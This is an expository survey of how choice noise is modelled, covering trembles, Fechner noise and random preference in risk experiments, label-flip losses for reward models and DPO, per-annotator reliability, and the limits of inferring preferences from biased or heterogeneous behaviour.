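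Trembles alone can't produce both the 18.3% reversal rate and the 13 dominated choices. If a student with fixed preferences errs with probability x on each choice, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2x(1−x). A reversal rate of 18.3% therefore requires an x of about 10%, and so an ε of about 0.20. With that ε, the students would have taken the dominated lottery about 94 times instead of 13. Setting ε to 0.028 matches the 13 dominated choices, but trembles then account for reversals in only about 3% of the repeated pairs.

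Fechner noise has a different problem. The error rate it predicts depends on the difference in value between two lotteries, and a lottery can dominate another without being worth much more. Suppose someone who values money in proportion to the amount compares an 80% chance of £10 first with a 75% chance of £10, and then with £7.50 for certain. The difference in value is 50p in both cases, so Fechner noise with a fixed variance predicts equally many errors. But an 80% chance of a prize is obviously better than a 75% chance of the same prize, while the comparison with the certain sum requires some thought. Noise large enough to produce frequent reversals in the hard comparison also produces too many in the obvious one.

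Adding a tremble helps a model predict fewer dominated choices, because the fit can treat a few serious errors as slips and reduce the noise everywhere else. Loomes and colleagues found this under rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes. Adding a tremble to Fechner noise gave likelihood-ratio statistics of 166.6 in one group and 232.5 in the other, too large to be credibly explained by chance. In the £30 group, it cut the noise parameter from 0.27 to 0.144, which would correspond to nearly doubling β in a softmax model.

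The best model overall used random preference instead of Fechner noise, together with rank-dependent utility and a tremble. Varying tastes explain the frequent reversals without predicting any dominated choices, and the tremble accounts for the 13 dominated choices that occurred.

Comparing the two kinds of noise requires a different test from the one for adding a tremble, because neither model is a special case of the other. The critical values 2.71 and 3.84 therefore don't apply. The observer can calculate the difference in log-likelihood between the two models for each person and check whether the average difference is large compared with its standard error.

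The advantage of random preference also came largely from the dominance problems, which made up only a ninth of the choices. Without them, Fechner noise with trembles fit best in one group and tied with random preference in the other. On this evidence, an observer whose agent never faces a dominated option has little reason to give up softmax plus a tremble. If dominated options are common, the observer should compare that model with random preference plus a tremble.

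The students also slipped less often with practice. In the £30 group, the tremble rate in the best model fell from 0.111 at the start to 0.014 by the end of the 90 choices, so the probability of taking a dominated lottery by mistake fell from about 5.6% to 0.7%. If the decline was exponential, the rate halved about every 30 choices. A constant ε would be too low for the early choices and too high for the late ones. An observer with a long record should fit the early and late parts separately before concluding that an agent has a lasting tendency to slip.

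### Results that favour other error models

Other studies disagree about how well a constant error rate works on its own. Carbone's *Investigation to Stochastic Preference Theory Using Experimental Data* found that it did not fit particularly well and that Fechner noise and random preference did considerably better. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, consider a constant rate inadequate in most circumstances. They also criticise basic Fechner noise for predicting many more dominance violations than people commit.

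Carbone and Hey's person-by-person comparison was more favourable to the constant error rate. After the penalty for extra parameters, a model with a constant error ranked first for 60 of the 80 subjects in the first session and 56 in the second. When they combined the two sessions, the number fell to 49.

Their results also depended heavily on the theory of preference. The table shows how many subjects each kind of error fit better in the first session under four of their nine theories:

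| Theory of preference | Constant error fit better | Fechner noise fit better |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutrality | 52 | 28 |
| Expected utility | 31 | 49 |
| Regret theory | 20 | 60 |
| Rank-dependent utility, Quiggin's weighting | 56 | 24 |

A poor theory of preference can create the appearance of a tremble, as the first row illustrates. Risk neutrality assumes that people care only about the average payout, which is wrong for many of them. A cautious person will often turn down a lottery with a much higher average payout. The model will count this as an error despite the wide gap in value between the options, and a constant error rate fits such errors better than Fechner noise does. A poor theory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the constant error also did better under rank-dependent utility, which was among the best-fitting theories. Carbone and Hey concluded that the searches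 for the right error model and the right theory of preference may not be independent.

They also tested whether the two kinds of error were randomly ordered in each person's ranking of the 18 models. In the combined data, the ranking significantly favoured Fechner noise for 32 people and the constant error for 21. Chance would produce about four significant results in total. This test probably overstates the number of clear cases, because many of the nine theories make similar predictions and a slight advantage for one kind of error can move several similar models up the ranking together.

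### What can pass for a tremble

Even with enough data to reject softmax, the cause may not be a tremble. Softmax uses the same β for every pair, but some comparisons are harder than others. In the 84/84/93 example, the log-odds for A over C are smaller than the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C. A tremble would explain this, but so would noise that is 28% larger when the agent compares A with C than in the other two comparisons. Collecting 3,000 choices from the same pairs would make the likelihood-ratio statistic highly significant under either explanation.

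Butler and colleagues found evidence that noise varies with the comparison. They gave 138 students two types of bet, a fairly high chance of £10 and a 25% chance of £40. The students compared each bet with guaranteed sums from £4 to £10 and with small chances of winning £60, and made every choice at least three times. If noise belongs to the individual bet, the same bet should appear noisier in both sets of comparisons. Instead, the £40 bet appeared noisier against the guaranteed sums and the £10 bet appeared noisier against the chances of £60. Both results make sense if people compare similar options more precisely. This may also explain why people so rarely choose dominated lotteries, since the two lotteries in a dominance problem often differ in only one respect.

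The observer can tell uneven noise from a tremble by widening the difference in value between two options without making them less alike, for instance by raising the larger of two guaranteed sums of money. Errors from noise should then disappear, while trembles should continue at the same rate.

Differences between agents can also look like trembles when the observer pools their choices. Suppose half the agents have gaps of 1 between neighbouring items, the other half have gaps of 3, and none of them ever tremble. Their pooled choices favour A over B and B over C about 84% of the time, and A over C about 94% of the time. The softmax-plus-tremble model fits these frequencies exactly with an ε of 0.084. The fitted tremble reflects the less consistent half of the group, who make most of the errors on the A–C pair.

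Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, give a further reason to be careful with pooled data. They tested six restrictions on choice probabilities and found support for two. They found no support for the restrictions on differences between people that make pooled data informative. An observer with enough choices from each agent should therefore test for a tremble one agent at a time. With fewer choices, the observer can let utilities and β vary between agents in a single model and test whether adding ε still improves the fit.

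## Noise rates in reward learning from human comparisons

The tests for a tremble rely on repeated questions and on pairs with a wide gap, and developers who train AI systems on human judgements often have neither. They may collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons but ask about each pair only once, so they usually assume a noise rate instead of estimating it. The assumed rate enters through the training loss, the quantity to be minimised. Three losses with similar formulas handle a mistaken answer very differently.

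### Reward models

A reward model is a neural network that gives each response to a prompt a number r for how good it is. Developers train it on annotators' choices between two responses to the same prompt. The model predicts that an annotator will prefer A to B with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is softmax with two options, r in place of u, and β set to one. Training minimises the average of −ln P over the recorded choices, which is equivalent to maximising the softmax likelihood. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly.

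The data are very sparse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in just one. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model can work with fewer because it computes scores from features of the text, so a comparison between two poems also changes the scores of other poems. But because each comparison is made only once, we can't tell from the data how often an annotator would answer the same question differently.

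In their main derivation of the formula, Sun and colleagues assume that each annotator judges a response by its true value plus a personal bias, and always picks the response they judge higher. The randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. Sun and colleagues also note that the same formula follows if the randomness lies in the individual comparison, as it does for an agent that sometimes misjudges value.

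### The 10% assumption

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) included a tremble in an early and influential reward model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. The model scored a clip by adding up the rewards of its steps. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

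"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) adds to the softmax "a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random", on the grounds that human raters have a constant probability of error, which doesn't fall to zero however large the difference in reward becomes. This is the softmax-plus-tremble model with ε = 0.1. It limits the predicted probability of either answer to 95%, and therefore the log-odds to 2.94.

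Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% tremble rate rather than estimating it. They list the tremble among several changes that had helped in early experiments, but none of their six ablations, which alter one part of the method at a time, removes it. The ablations also used answers from a program that never errs, so removing the tremble there couldn't have shown how much it helps with people.

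### A tremble is a label flip at half the rate

Later papers usually describe the noise as a label flip. The annotator first forms an answer by the Bradley–Terry formula, and then the recorded answer is the opposite one with probability f. If g is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the probability that the record favours A is

(1−f)·σ(g) + f·σ(−g) = (1−2f)·σ(g) + f

The right-hand side is the mixture formula for two options with ε = 2f. A tremble of ε (here 10%) therefore gives every record the same probability as a flip rate of ε/2 (here 5%), so the two cannot be distinguished with any amount of data.

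The factor of two between the tremble probability and the flip rate is easy to miss, because *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses ε for the flip rate. A practitioner who copies a value of 0.1 from one convention to the other will double or halve the assumed noise.

### Three losses

Let g now be the reward of the response the annotator preferred minus the reward of the other, so that a negative g means the model disagrees with the label. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is L(g) = −ln σ(g). Three common modifications use a flip rate f:

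- Mixture likelihood: −ln[(1−f)·σ(g) + f·σ(−g)]
- Label smoothing: (1−f)·L(g) + f·L(−g)
- Unbiased correction: [(1−f)·L(g) − f·L(−g)] / (1−2f)

The last two are best known from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the reward of a response as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model. It then minimises the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Chowdhury and colleagues credit the smoothed version, called conservative DPO, to a 2023 proposal by Mitchell, and introduce the corrected version as robust DPO. Both also work for ordinary reward models.

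Suppose f is 0.05 and the model scores one response 10 above the other. The table compares a label that contradicts the model with one that agrees. The pull is the rate at which the loss falls as g rises, so a positive pull moves the model towards the label.

| Loss | Value, label contradicts | Pull | Value, label agrees | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
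| Mixture likelihood | 2.99 | 0.0008 | 0.05 | 0.00004 |
| Label smoothing | 9.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Unbiased correction | 10.56 | 1.06 | −0.56 | 0.06 |

With the mixture, the contradictory label has probability 0.95 × 0.000045 + 0.05 × 0.99995, or about 0.0500. Nearly all of that comes from the flip term, so the label's pull almost vanishes, as it does for any ruled-out choice.

Smoothing averages the two losses instead of the two probabilities, which gives a loss of about 0.95 × 10, or 9.50. Its pull is σ(−g) − f, so it subtracts 0.05 from the plain pull whether or not the label is plausible. A misclick that contradicts a confident model therefore keeps 95% of its influence. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the smoothed loss as an upper bound on the mixture loss, but at this gap the bound is more than three times the mixture loss.

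The correction comes from asking for a loss whose average over random flips equals the plain loss on clean labels. Call it ℓ(g). If the clean label gives a gap of g, the recorded label gives g with probability 1−f and −g with probability f, so ℓ has to satisfy

(1−f)·ℓ(g) + f·ℓ(−g) = L(g)
(1−f)·ℓ(−g) + f·ℓ(g) = L(−g)

Multiplying the first equation by 1−f and the second by f, then subtracting the second from the first, gives (1−2f)·ℓ(g) = (1−f)·L(g) − f·L(−g). In the table's example, if A is truly the better response, 95 labels in 100 have a loss of −0.56 and five have a loss of 10.56. The average of the unrounded losses is 0.00005, which equals the plain loss on a clean label.

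The corrected loss therefore gives a misclick more influence than the plain loss does. The correct labels offset this extra influence on average, but may not in a small data set.

### What the losses learn from many labels

The next table gives the gap learned under each loss with enough labels for the same pair. It covers labels that all favour A, and labels with 5% flipped at random when the true gap is 4, so that 93.4% favour A.

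| Loss | Learned gap, all labels favour A | Learned gap, true gap 4 with 5% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | No limit | 2.65 |
| Mixture likelihood | No limit | 4.00 |
| Label smoothing | 2.94 | 2.10 |
| Unbiased correction | No limit | 4.00 |

Smoothing caps the reward gap at ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, because its pull reaches zero there, when σ(−g) = f. Beyond that point, even a correct label pushes the gap back. The mixture's pull on a consistent label is always positive, though it soon becomes tiny as the gap grows. The mixture also has a limit of 2.94, but it applies to the log-odds of the recorded answers and leaves the reward gap free.

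Flipped labels pull the observed choice frequencies towards 50%, which shrinks the estimated reward gaps, and label smoothing shrinks them further. A practitioner who wants to know the sizes of the gaps would do better with the unsmoothed loss.

Smoothing is still useful for preventing overconfidence. If each pair appears once, a large network can fit every label, including the mistakes, by making every gap enormous. Smoothing prevents this by capping the gap at 2.94. The corrected loss keeps rewarding larger gaps, because its gradient on a consistent label never drops below f/(1−2f) in size. A network that can fit every label can therefore lower this loss without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their guarantees by assuming bounded parameters and scores.

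With unlimited data and the right f, the mixture likelihood recovers the true gap, just as the correction does. The objection that the mixture likelihood is biased too is true of its loss, whose average over flips differs from the plain loss on clean labels.

The losses also make different assumptions about annotators. The mixture assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula except for slips at a constant rate. The correction also needs a constant slip rate, but the underlying preferences can follow another formula. Chowdhury and colleagues extend the correction to probit and to losses that assume no choice model. Smoothing treats every label as 95% reliable, even when everything else the model has learned suggests that the label is a slip.

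### Testing the losses with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues compared smoothing and the correction on a task where a language model must complete film reviews so that they are positive. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in reward, after flipping 40% of the labels at random, which corresponds to an ε of 0.8. The table gives the average reward of the final reviews.

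| Method | Clean labels, plain loss | Flipped labels, plain loss | Flipped labels, smoothing | Flipped labels, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction did best with both a reward model and DPO. Smoothing helped with the reward model but hurt with DPO. The test favours the correction because the flips were uniform, as the correction's derivation assumes. The test also left out the mixture likelihood, the other consistent method, so it can't show which of the two works better on a finite data set.

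Even with the right loss, label flips increase the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy. By one analysis, a flip rate of f multiplies that number by about 1/(1−2f)². That is 23% more comparisons than with clean labels at a flip rate of 5%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Random errors against cheap ones

Random flips are equally likely on easy and hard pairs, whereas softmax errors fall mostly on close pairs. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested two similar kinds of error separately. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a data set in which annotators rate how much better one response is than another on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the ratings. In one version, they moved each corrupted rating up or down by one level. In the other, they replaced it with a uniform draw from the seven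 levels, which is a tremble over ratings. They then measured how often each model ranked pairs correctly on two benchmarks, where guessing scores about 0.5.

| Ratings corrupted | RewardBench, one-level shift | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, one-level shift | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 0.673 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.669 | 0.629 |
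| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.655 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 0.647 | 0.452 |

Shifting every rating by one level did not visibly hurt performance, but random ratings left the model with nothing to learn. With 25% random ratings, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but the error rate on RewardBench rose from 15.7% to 19.6%, although Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance matches the baseline. Some of that increase may be chance, since RewardBench scores also vary by nearly 0.04 under one-level shifts, with no steady trend.

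The shifts are described as systematic, but they go up and down equally often, so they tend to cancel out. More importantly, a one-level shift never reverses a preference. At most it turns a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference. A random rating reverses a preference three times in seven, so corrupting 25% of the ratings this way reverses about 11% of the preferences. The experiment shows that slips do more damage than small misjudgements when both affect the same number of ratings, but it doesn't compare them at equal numbers of reversals.

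Softmax errors reverse preferences. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested a high rate of these errors, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a human annotator to label 300,000 pairs of responses. In the noiseless version, the model always chose the response it scored higher, and in the noisy version it chose by the Bradley–Terry formula. The noise changed 33.6% of the labels, about as many as if the two scores in every pair differed by 0.7.

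They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels, used each to pick the best of many responses, and scored the picks with the large model. With noiseless labels, the highest score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same curve fit well with the noisy labels, though the share of variation it explained fell from 99.2% to 95.1% for the smallest model and from 98.9% to 96.3% for the next size up. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise reduced reward. The study didn't test random flips, so it doesn't show whether slips would do more harm.

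In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of the labels contradicted the true rewards even though the flip rate was zero. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference data are corrupted or inconsistent, but this does not imply a flip rate of 0.2 to 0.4.

### Setting the noise rate

A developer can estimate f here too by adding questions with obvious answers, such as a good response against a response to a different prompt, and taking the error rate on them as f. If annotators get 6 of 200 such questions wrong, f is about 0.03, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.06. The estimate will be too low if annotators recognise the test questions and answer them more carefully.

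Asking the same annotator a question twice is also informative, but how to interpret the answers depends on where the Bradley–Terry randomness comes from. If each annotator has fixed opinions and only slips, as in the main derivation by Sun and colleagues, the two answers differ 9.5% of the time when f is 0.05, however close the pair is. If annotators also misjudge close pairs at random, their answers will differ more often on those pairs. Comparing how often repeated answers differ on close and easy pairs shows which account is more accurate. The repeats should be far enough apart that annotators don't remember their first answer.

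Agreement between annotators can give each one a separate rate. Suppose three people label the same clear-cut pairs and slip independently. Let m₁₂ be the share of pairs on which the first two agree minus the share on which they disagree. It equals (1−2f₁)(1−2f₂), and likewise for the other two combinations, so

(1−2f₁)² = m₁₂·m₁₃ / m₂₃

If three annotators have flip rates of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, the first and second agree on 93.2% of pairs, the first and third on 78.8%, and the second and third on 77.0%. From these figures, the formula returns 0.02 for the first annotator. If some pairs are close, the annotators agree less often and the formula overestimates all three flip rates. If this lowers each m by a fifth, the first annotator's estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.07. Annotators may also disagree for reasons the data don't record, and this method would count those disagreements as slips.

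Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the flip rate is known, but suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. Because the validation labels also contain flips, their mixture likelihood is a better criterion for comparing candidate rates than the smoothed or corrected loss. The scale of those losses changes with f, so their values at different rates are hard to compare.

### A separate rate for each annotator

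Large data sets combine careful annotators with careless ones. The method of Cao and colleagues estimates a reliability for each annotator during training, which is one minus that person's flip rate. It uses the EM algorithm, like earlier methods for crowdsourced labels. For each label, it calculates the probability w that the label is correct:

w = (1−f)·σ(g) / [(1−f)·σ(g) + f·σ(−g)]

It then trains on w·L(g) + (1−w)·L(−g), and resets each annotator's reliability to the average w of that person's labels. To save computing time, the practical version adjusts the reliabilities slightly after each small batch instead of recalculating them from all the data.

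The training loss has the same form as label smoothing, but the weight w on the given label depends on what the model has learned. At the start, the model scores all responses about equally, so w is close to 1−f, where f is the annotator's flip rate, and the method behaves like smoothing. Later, if a label from an annotator with a flip rate of 0.05 contradicts a score gap of 10, w drops to 0.0009. The gradient with respect to the gap then has size 0.0008, exactly as it would under the mixture likelihood, because the method maximises that likelihood with one flip rate per person.

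Cao and colleagues prove that the updates recover each annotator's true reliability if the model's predicted probabilities are already correct and aren't all one half. In practice, the model has to learn the preferences and the reliabilities from the same labels. If a large network memorises the labels, every w approaches one and every annotator appears perfectly reliable. Calculating each label's w from a model that hasn't trained on that label would guard against this.

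They added the method to DPO and three related algorithms, using two language models with seven and eight billion parameters. Win rates rose by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's. They also report clear gains on MultiPref, a data set with several real annotators. The better win rates show that the weighting helps training, but the estimated reliabilities could still be inaccurate. Practitioners could check these estimates against the obvious-answer questions if they keep those questions out of the training data.

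A model with one noise rate per person still treats slips as equally likely on every pair. In the model from *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), annotators instead first answer by the Bradley–Terry formula, and their answer then flips with a probability that depends on the content and on how the two responses relate to each other. This is more realistic if, say, tired annotators make more mistakes on long responses, but it makes the noise harder to separate from the preferences. If 70% of the labels for a pair favour A, then A may be better, or B may be better and the pair may have a flip rate above one half. More labels cannot show which is true unless the model limits how the flip rate varies.

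## Errors that are systematic rather than random

Once the utilities are fixed, the softmax-plus-tremble model treats every error as random. Softmax favours better options, but errors are otherwise not biased towards any particular option, even in the version with persistent lapses. People also make the same mistake repeatedly because they believe something false, give in to a temptation or overlook an option. The model has no term for these systematic errors, so it attributes them to preferences.

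### How a mistake becomes a preference

Suppose Alice values lunch at a vegetarian café more than a doughnut, but she passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in to temptation on 70% of days. The model never assigns the worse of two options a probability above one half, whatever the values of β and ε. An observer who fits the model will therefore conclude that she prefers doughnuts, by a gap of 0.85 if ε is zero.

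More data make the observer more confident in this conclusion. Suppose the observer compares a utility gap of 0.85 in favour of doughnuts with an equal gap in favour of the café. After ten lunches, seven of them doughnuts, the odds are 30 to 1 for doughnuts. After 100 lunches in the same proportion, they are about 500 trillion to 1. The observer can't detect the error from the fit, because the model reproduces the 70% exactly and will probably predict next month's lunches well. The error does harm when someone uses the inferred utilities to act for Alice, for example by ordering her lunch in advance.

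*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Inferring beliefs and temptations along with utilities

One solution is to give the simulated agent some human failings. The agent still chooses by softmax, with no tremble, but it may calculate expected utility from false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. It may also discount the future hyperbolically, multiplying a utility d steps away by 1/(1+kd), where k measures the agent's impatience.

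Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as an option gets closer. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 when Alice eats it and −8 one step later, and the café meal is worth 6. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 2 in total and the meal 6. When Alice sets out, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café six, so the discounted values are 0.67 for the doughnut and 0.86 for the meal, and she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the values are 6 and 2, so she goes in.

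Evans and colleagues call an agent naive if it doesn't foresee this reversal and sophisticated if it does. A sophisticated agent may take a longer route to the café to avoid passing the shop. An observer who assumed consistent preferences would have to explain that detour as noise or a preference for long walks.

One method assigns a prior to the utilities, the beliefs, the discount rate, the type of agent and the noise, then calculates a joint posterior from the observed route. When the agent heads for the café but ends up with a doughnut, the method infers either very high noise or a naive agent. If the agent is naive, it must value the café more than the doughnut, since it set off towards the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

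The detour is ambiguous in another way if the noodle shop is closed. The agent may have been avoiding temptation, or it may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Both explanations have some posterior probability, and the inferred utility of noodles depends on how strongly the agent believed the shop was open.

In one example, an agent chooses doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. The method gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because the café trip includes a detour that suggests the agent was trying to avoid temptation. A version without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise.

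Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgments. They asked 120 people to rate explanations for a single trip by someone who had previously gone to the café. The highest-rated explanations were that the person had given in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips, and the three most common kinds were also the three that the model ranked highest. But when 50 people saw the three trips, only 54% said that the agent preferred the café, with a 95% interval of 47% to 61%. That is consistent with an even split, so it only weakly supports the 0.59. It still shows that many people don't simply infer a preference for whatever the agent chose most often. Because the agents were imaginary, the experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's and can't show that either are correct.

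### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

A broader model of mistakes also gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens when the observer assumes nothing about how the agent errs. Their argument has five steps:

1. An agent's behaviour results from a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into actions. The planner includes all the agent's biases.
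2. For any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly the observed behaviour. Even complete knowledge of what the agent would do in every situation therefore rules out no reward function.
3. The natural remedy is to favour the simplest explanation, meaning the planner and reward function that the shortest computer program can produce.
4. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than that.
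5. A sensible explanation is more complex, because it must also specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how large they are.

They give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards | Zero for everything | The agent wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | The agent never errs |
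| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | The agent always does what it least wants |

A sensible explanation of behaviour also has an opposite that is about equally simple. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same. In one example, a poker player calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that her opponent's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Her call fits both explanations, although the rewards are opposite.

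Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second and fourth steps, assuming a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fifth is a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that biases vary in ways a short rule can't easily capture (for instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine). The conjecture matters only for the stronger claim that a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations. If it is false, simplicity still can't distinguish a sensible explanation from the absurd ones, because they would be about equally simple.

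This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which an observer can largely resolve by watching the agent in environments with different transition probabilities. Here the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observations would not help.

### What the softmax assumption buys

Armstrong and Mindermann think inference may still be possible, because people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones about the planner and the rewards, together with enough data, will determine the rest, but they don't prove it. Evans and colleagues make assumptions of this kind when they allow false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting but no other biases.

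The softmax-plus-tremble model makes a much stronger assumption, since its planner has only two free numbers, β and ε. This excludes the agent that wants nothing, because equal utilities predict uniform choice. The agent that always does what it least wants corresponds to a negative β. Reversing the signs of β and of every utility leaves βu(a) unchanged, so the observer can't use choices to distinguish this agent from one with a positive β and the opposite utilities. The observer rules it out by requiring β to be positive. The agent that never errs is harder to exclude. In a sequential problem, unrestricted rewards can always explain behaviour without any planning, so the observer has to restrict the rewards as well.

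Assuming that errors are random lets the observer infer a preference order from a single choice set and, with suitable questions, how much more the agent values one option than another. But under this assumption, the observer will mistake any consistent departure from the agent's values for part of those values. How far this distorts the inferred preferences depends on how the agent actually errs.

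### Options the agent never considered

An observer who is wrong about which options an agent was choosing from can infer the wrong preferences. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts in it. An observer who thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

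Suppose the shopper always takes the plain pack when she notices it, but notices it on only one trip in five. She then buys the flashy pack 80% of the time, and softmax gives a gap of 1.39 in its favour. A tremble can't correct this, just as it couldn't for Alice. If the observer knew which packs she noticed, the four trips in five when she noticed only the flashy pack would carry no information about her preference, and the rest would all favour the plain pack.

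Freedman and colleagues measured the effect with simulated people who showed a robot how to cross a grid containing lava. Each person gave the best demonstration from a limited set, and the robot used softmax to infer the costs of lava and of time, sometimes assuming the wrong set. With randomly generated sets, the median loss was zero, so the mistake often didn't change the robot's route. Losses were by far the largest when the person's set lacked the best demonstration and the person's set and the assumed set each had options the other lacked. In the worst case, the robot can infer the opposite of what is true.

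A small, realistic mistake about which routes a person considered also reduced the robot's reward substantially. In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. Those routes all crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The policy it learned earned 0.666 less reward than the one it would have learned from the correct set of routes, in a task where the goal was worth 2.

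The paper also proves that errors about the choice set cancel on average if the person would choose the same demonstration from either of two sets and the observer is equally likely to mistake each set for the other. An observer who lists everything on the shelf can't rely on this, because most of the errors will make the set too large.

### Assuming too much accuracy

When the utilities are unrestricted, the only effect of setting β too high is that the inferred utilities are too small. The mistake matters more when the observer has already fixed the scale of the utilities. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies this case with a robot that chooses among 1,000 candidate reward functions after five pieces of feedback. It compares a default β of 1 with a β fitted to 20 earlier pieces of feedback from simulated people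 pursuing rewards the robot already knew.

Setting β too high was much more harmful than setting it too low. A higher assumed β gives errors a lower probability, so a single error can make the robot almost reject the true reward function. If the person never errs, the true function remains among the best-fitting ones at any β, and a low value only leaves the robot less certain. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a lower β when in doubt.

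Their model has no tremble. Adding one would limit the effect of an isolated error but would help less with repeated errors in the same direction.

When the robot didn't know about a simulated person's bias, fitting β improved the inferred rewards if the person was short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments. The results were still often much worse than those from a robot that knew the bias. Fitting β made little difference if the person was too optimistic about outcomes.

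A good fit to people's choices didn't guarantee that the robot would find their true reward function. Softmax could almost perfectly reproduce the behaviour of very short-sighted people, who multiplied rewards by 0.1 for each step of delay. But many different reward functions fit that behaviour about equally well, so the robot couldn't identify the true one. Checking only how well the model predicts choices would not reveal this problem.

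In a study with seven people, fitting β helped when they demonstrated routes using deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference when they compared two routes, because they answered almost perfectly. The study is small, but it suggests that an observer who combines different kinds of feedback should estimate a separate β for each.

### Annotators who look noisy because they differ

Reward models combine answers from many people, usually without a record of who gave them or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the model. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students.

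Suppose 80% of users prefer the other content, 20% prefer the grant information, and nobody makes a mistake. The pooled answers split 80 to 20. Softmax can fit this split with a gap of 1.39 and frequent misjudgements, but a very wide gap with an ε of 0.4 fits equally well. In both cases, the fitted noise is actually disagreement between users. Both fits also hide how much the answer matters to each group. If the grant information is worth 1 less than the other content to the 80%, who have high incomes, but 20 more to the 20%, who have low incomes, its average advantage is 3.2, yet the model ranks it lower.

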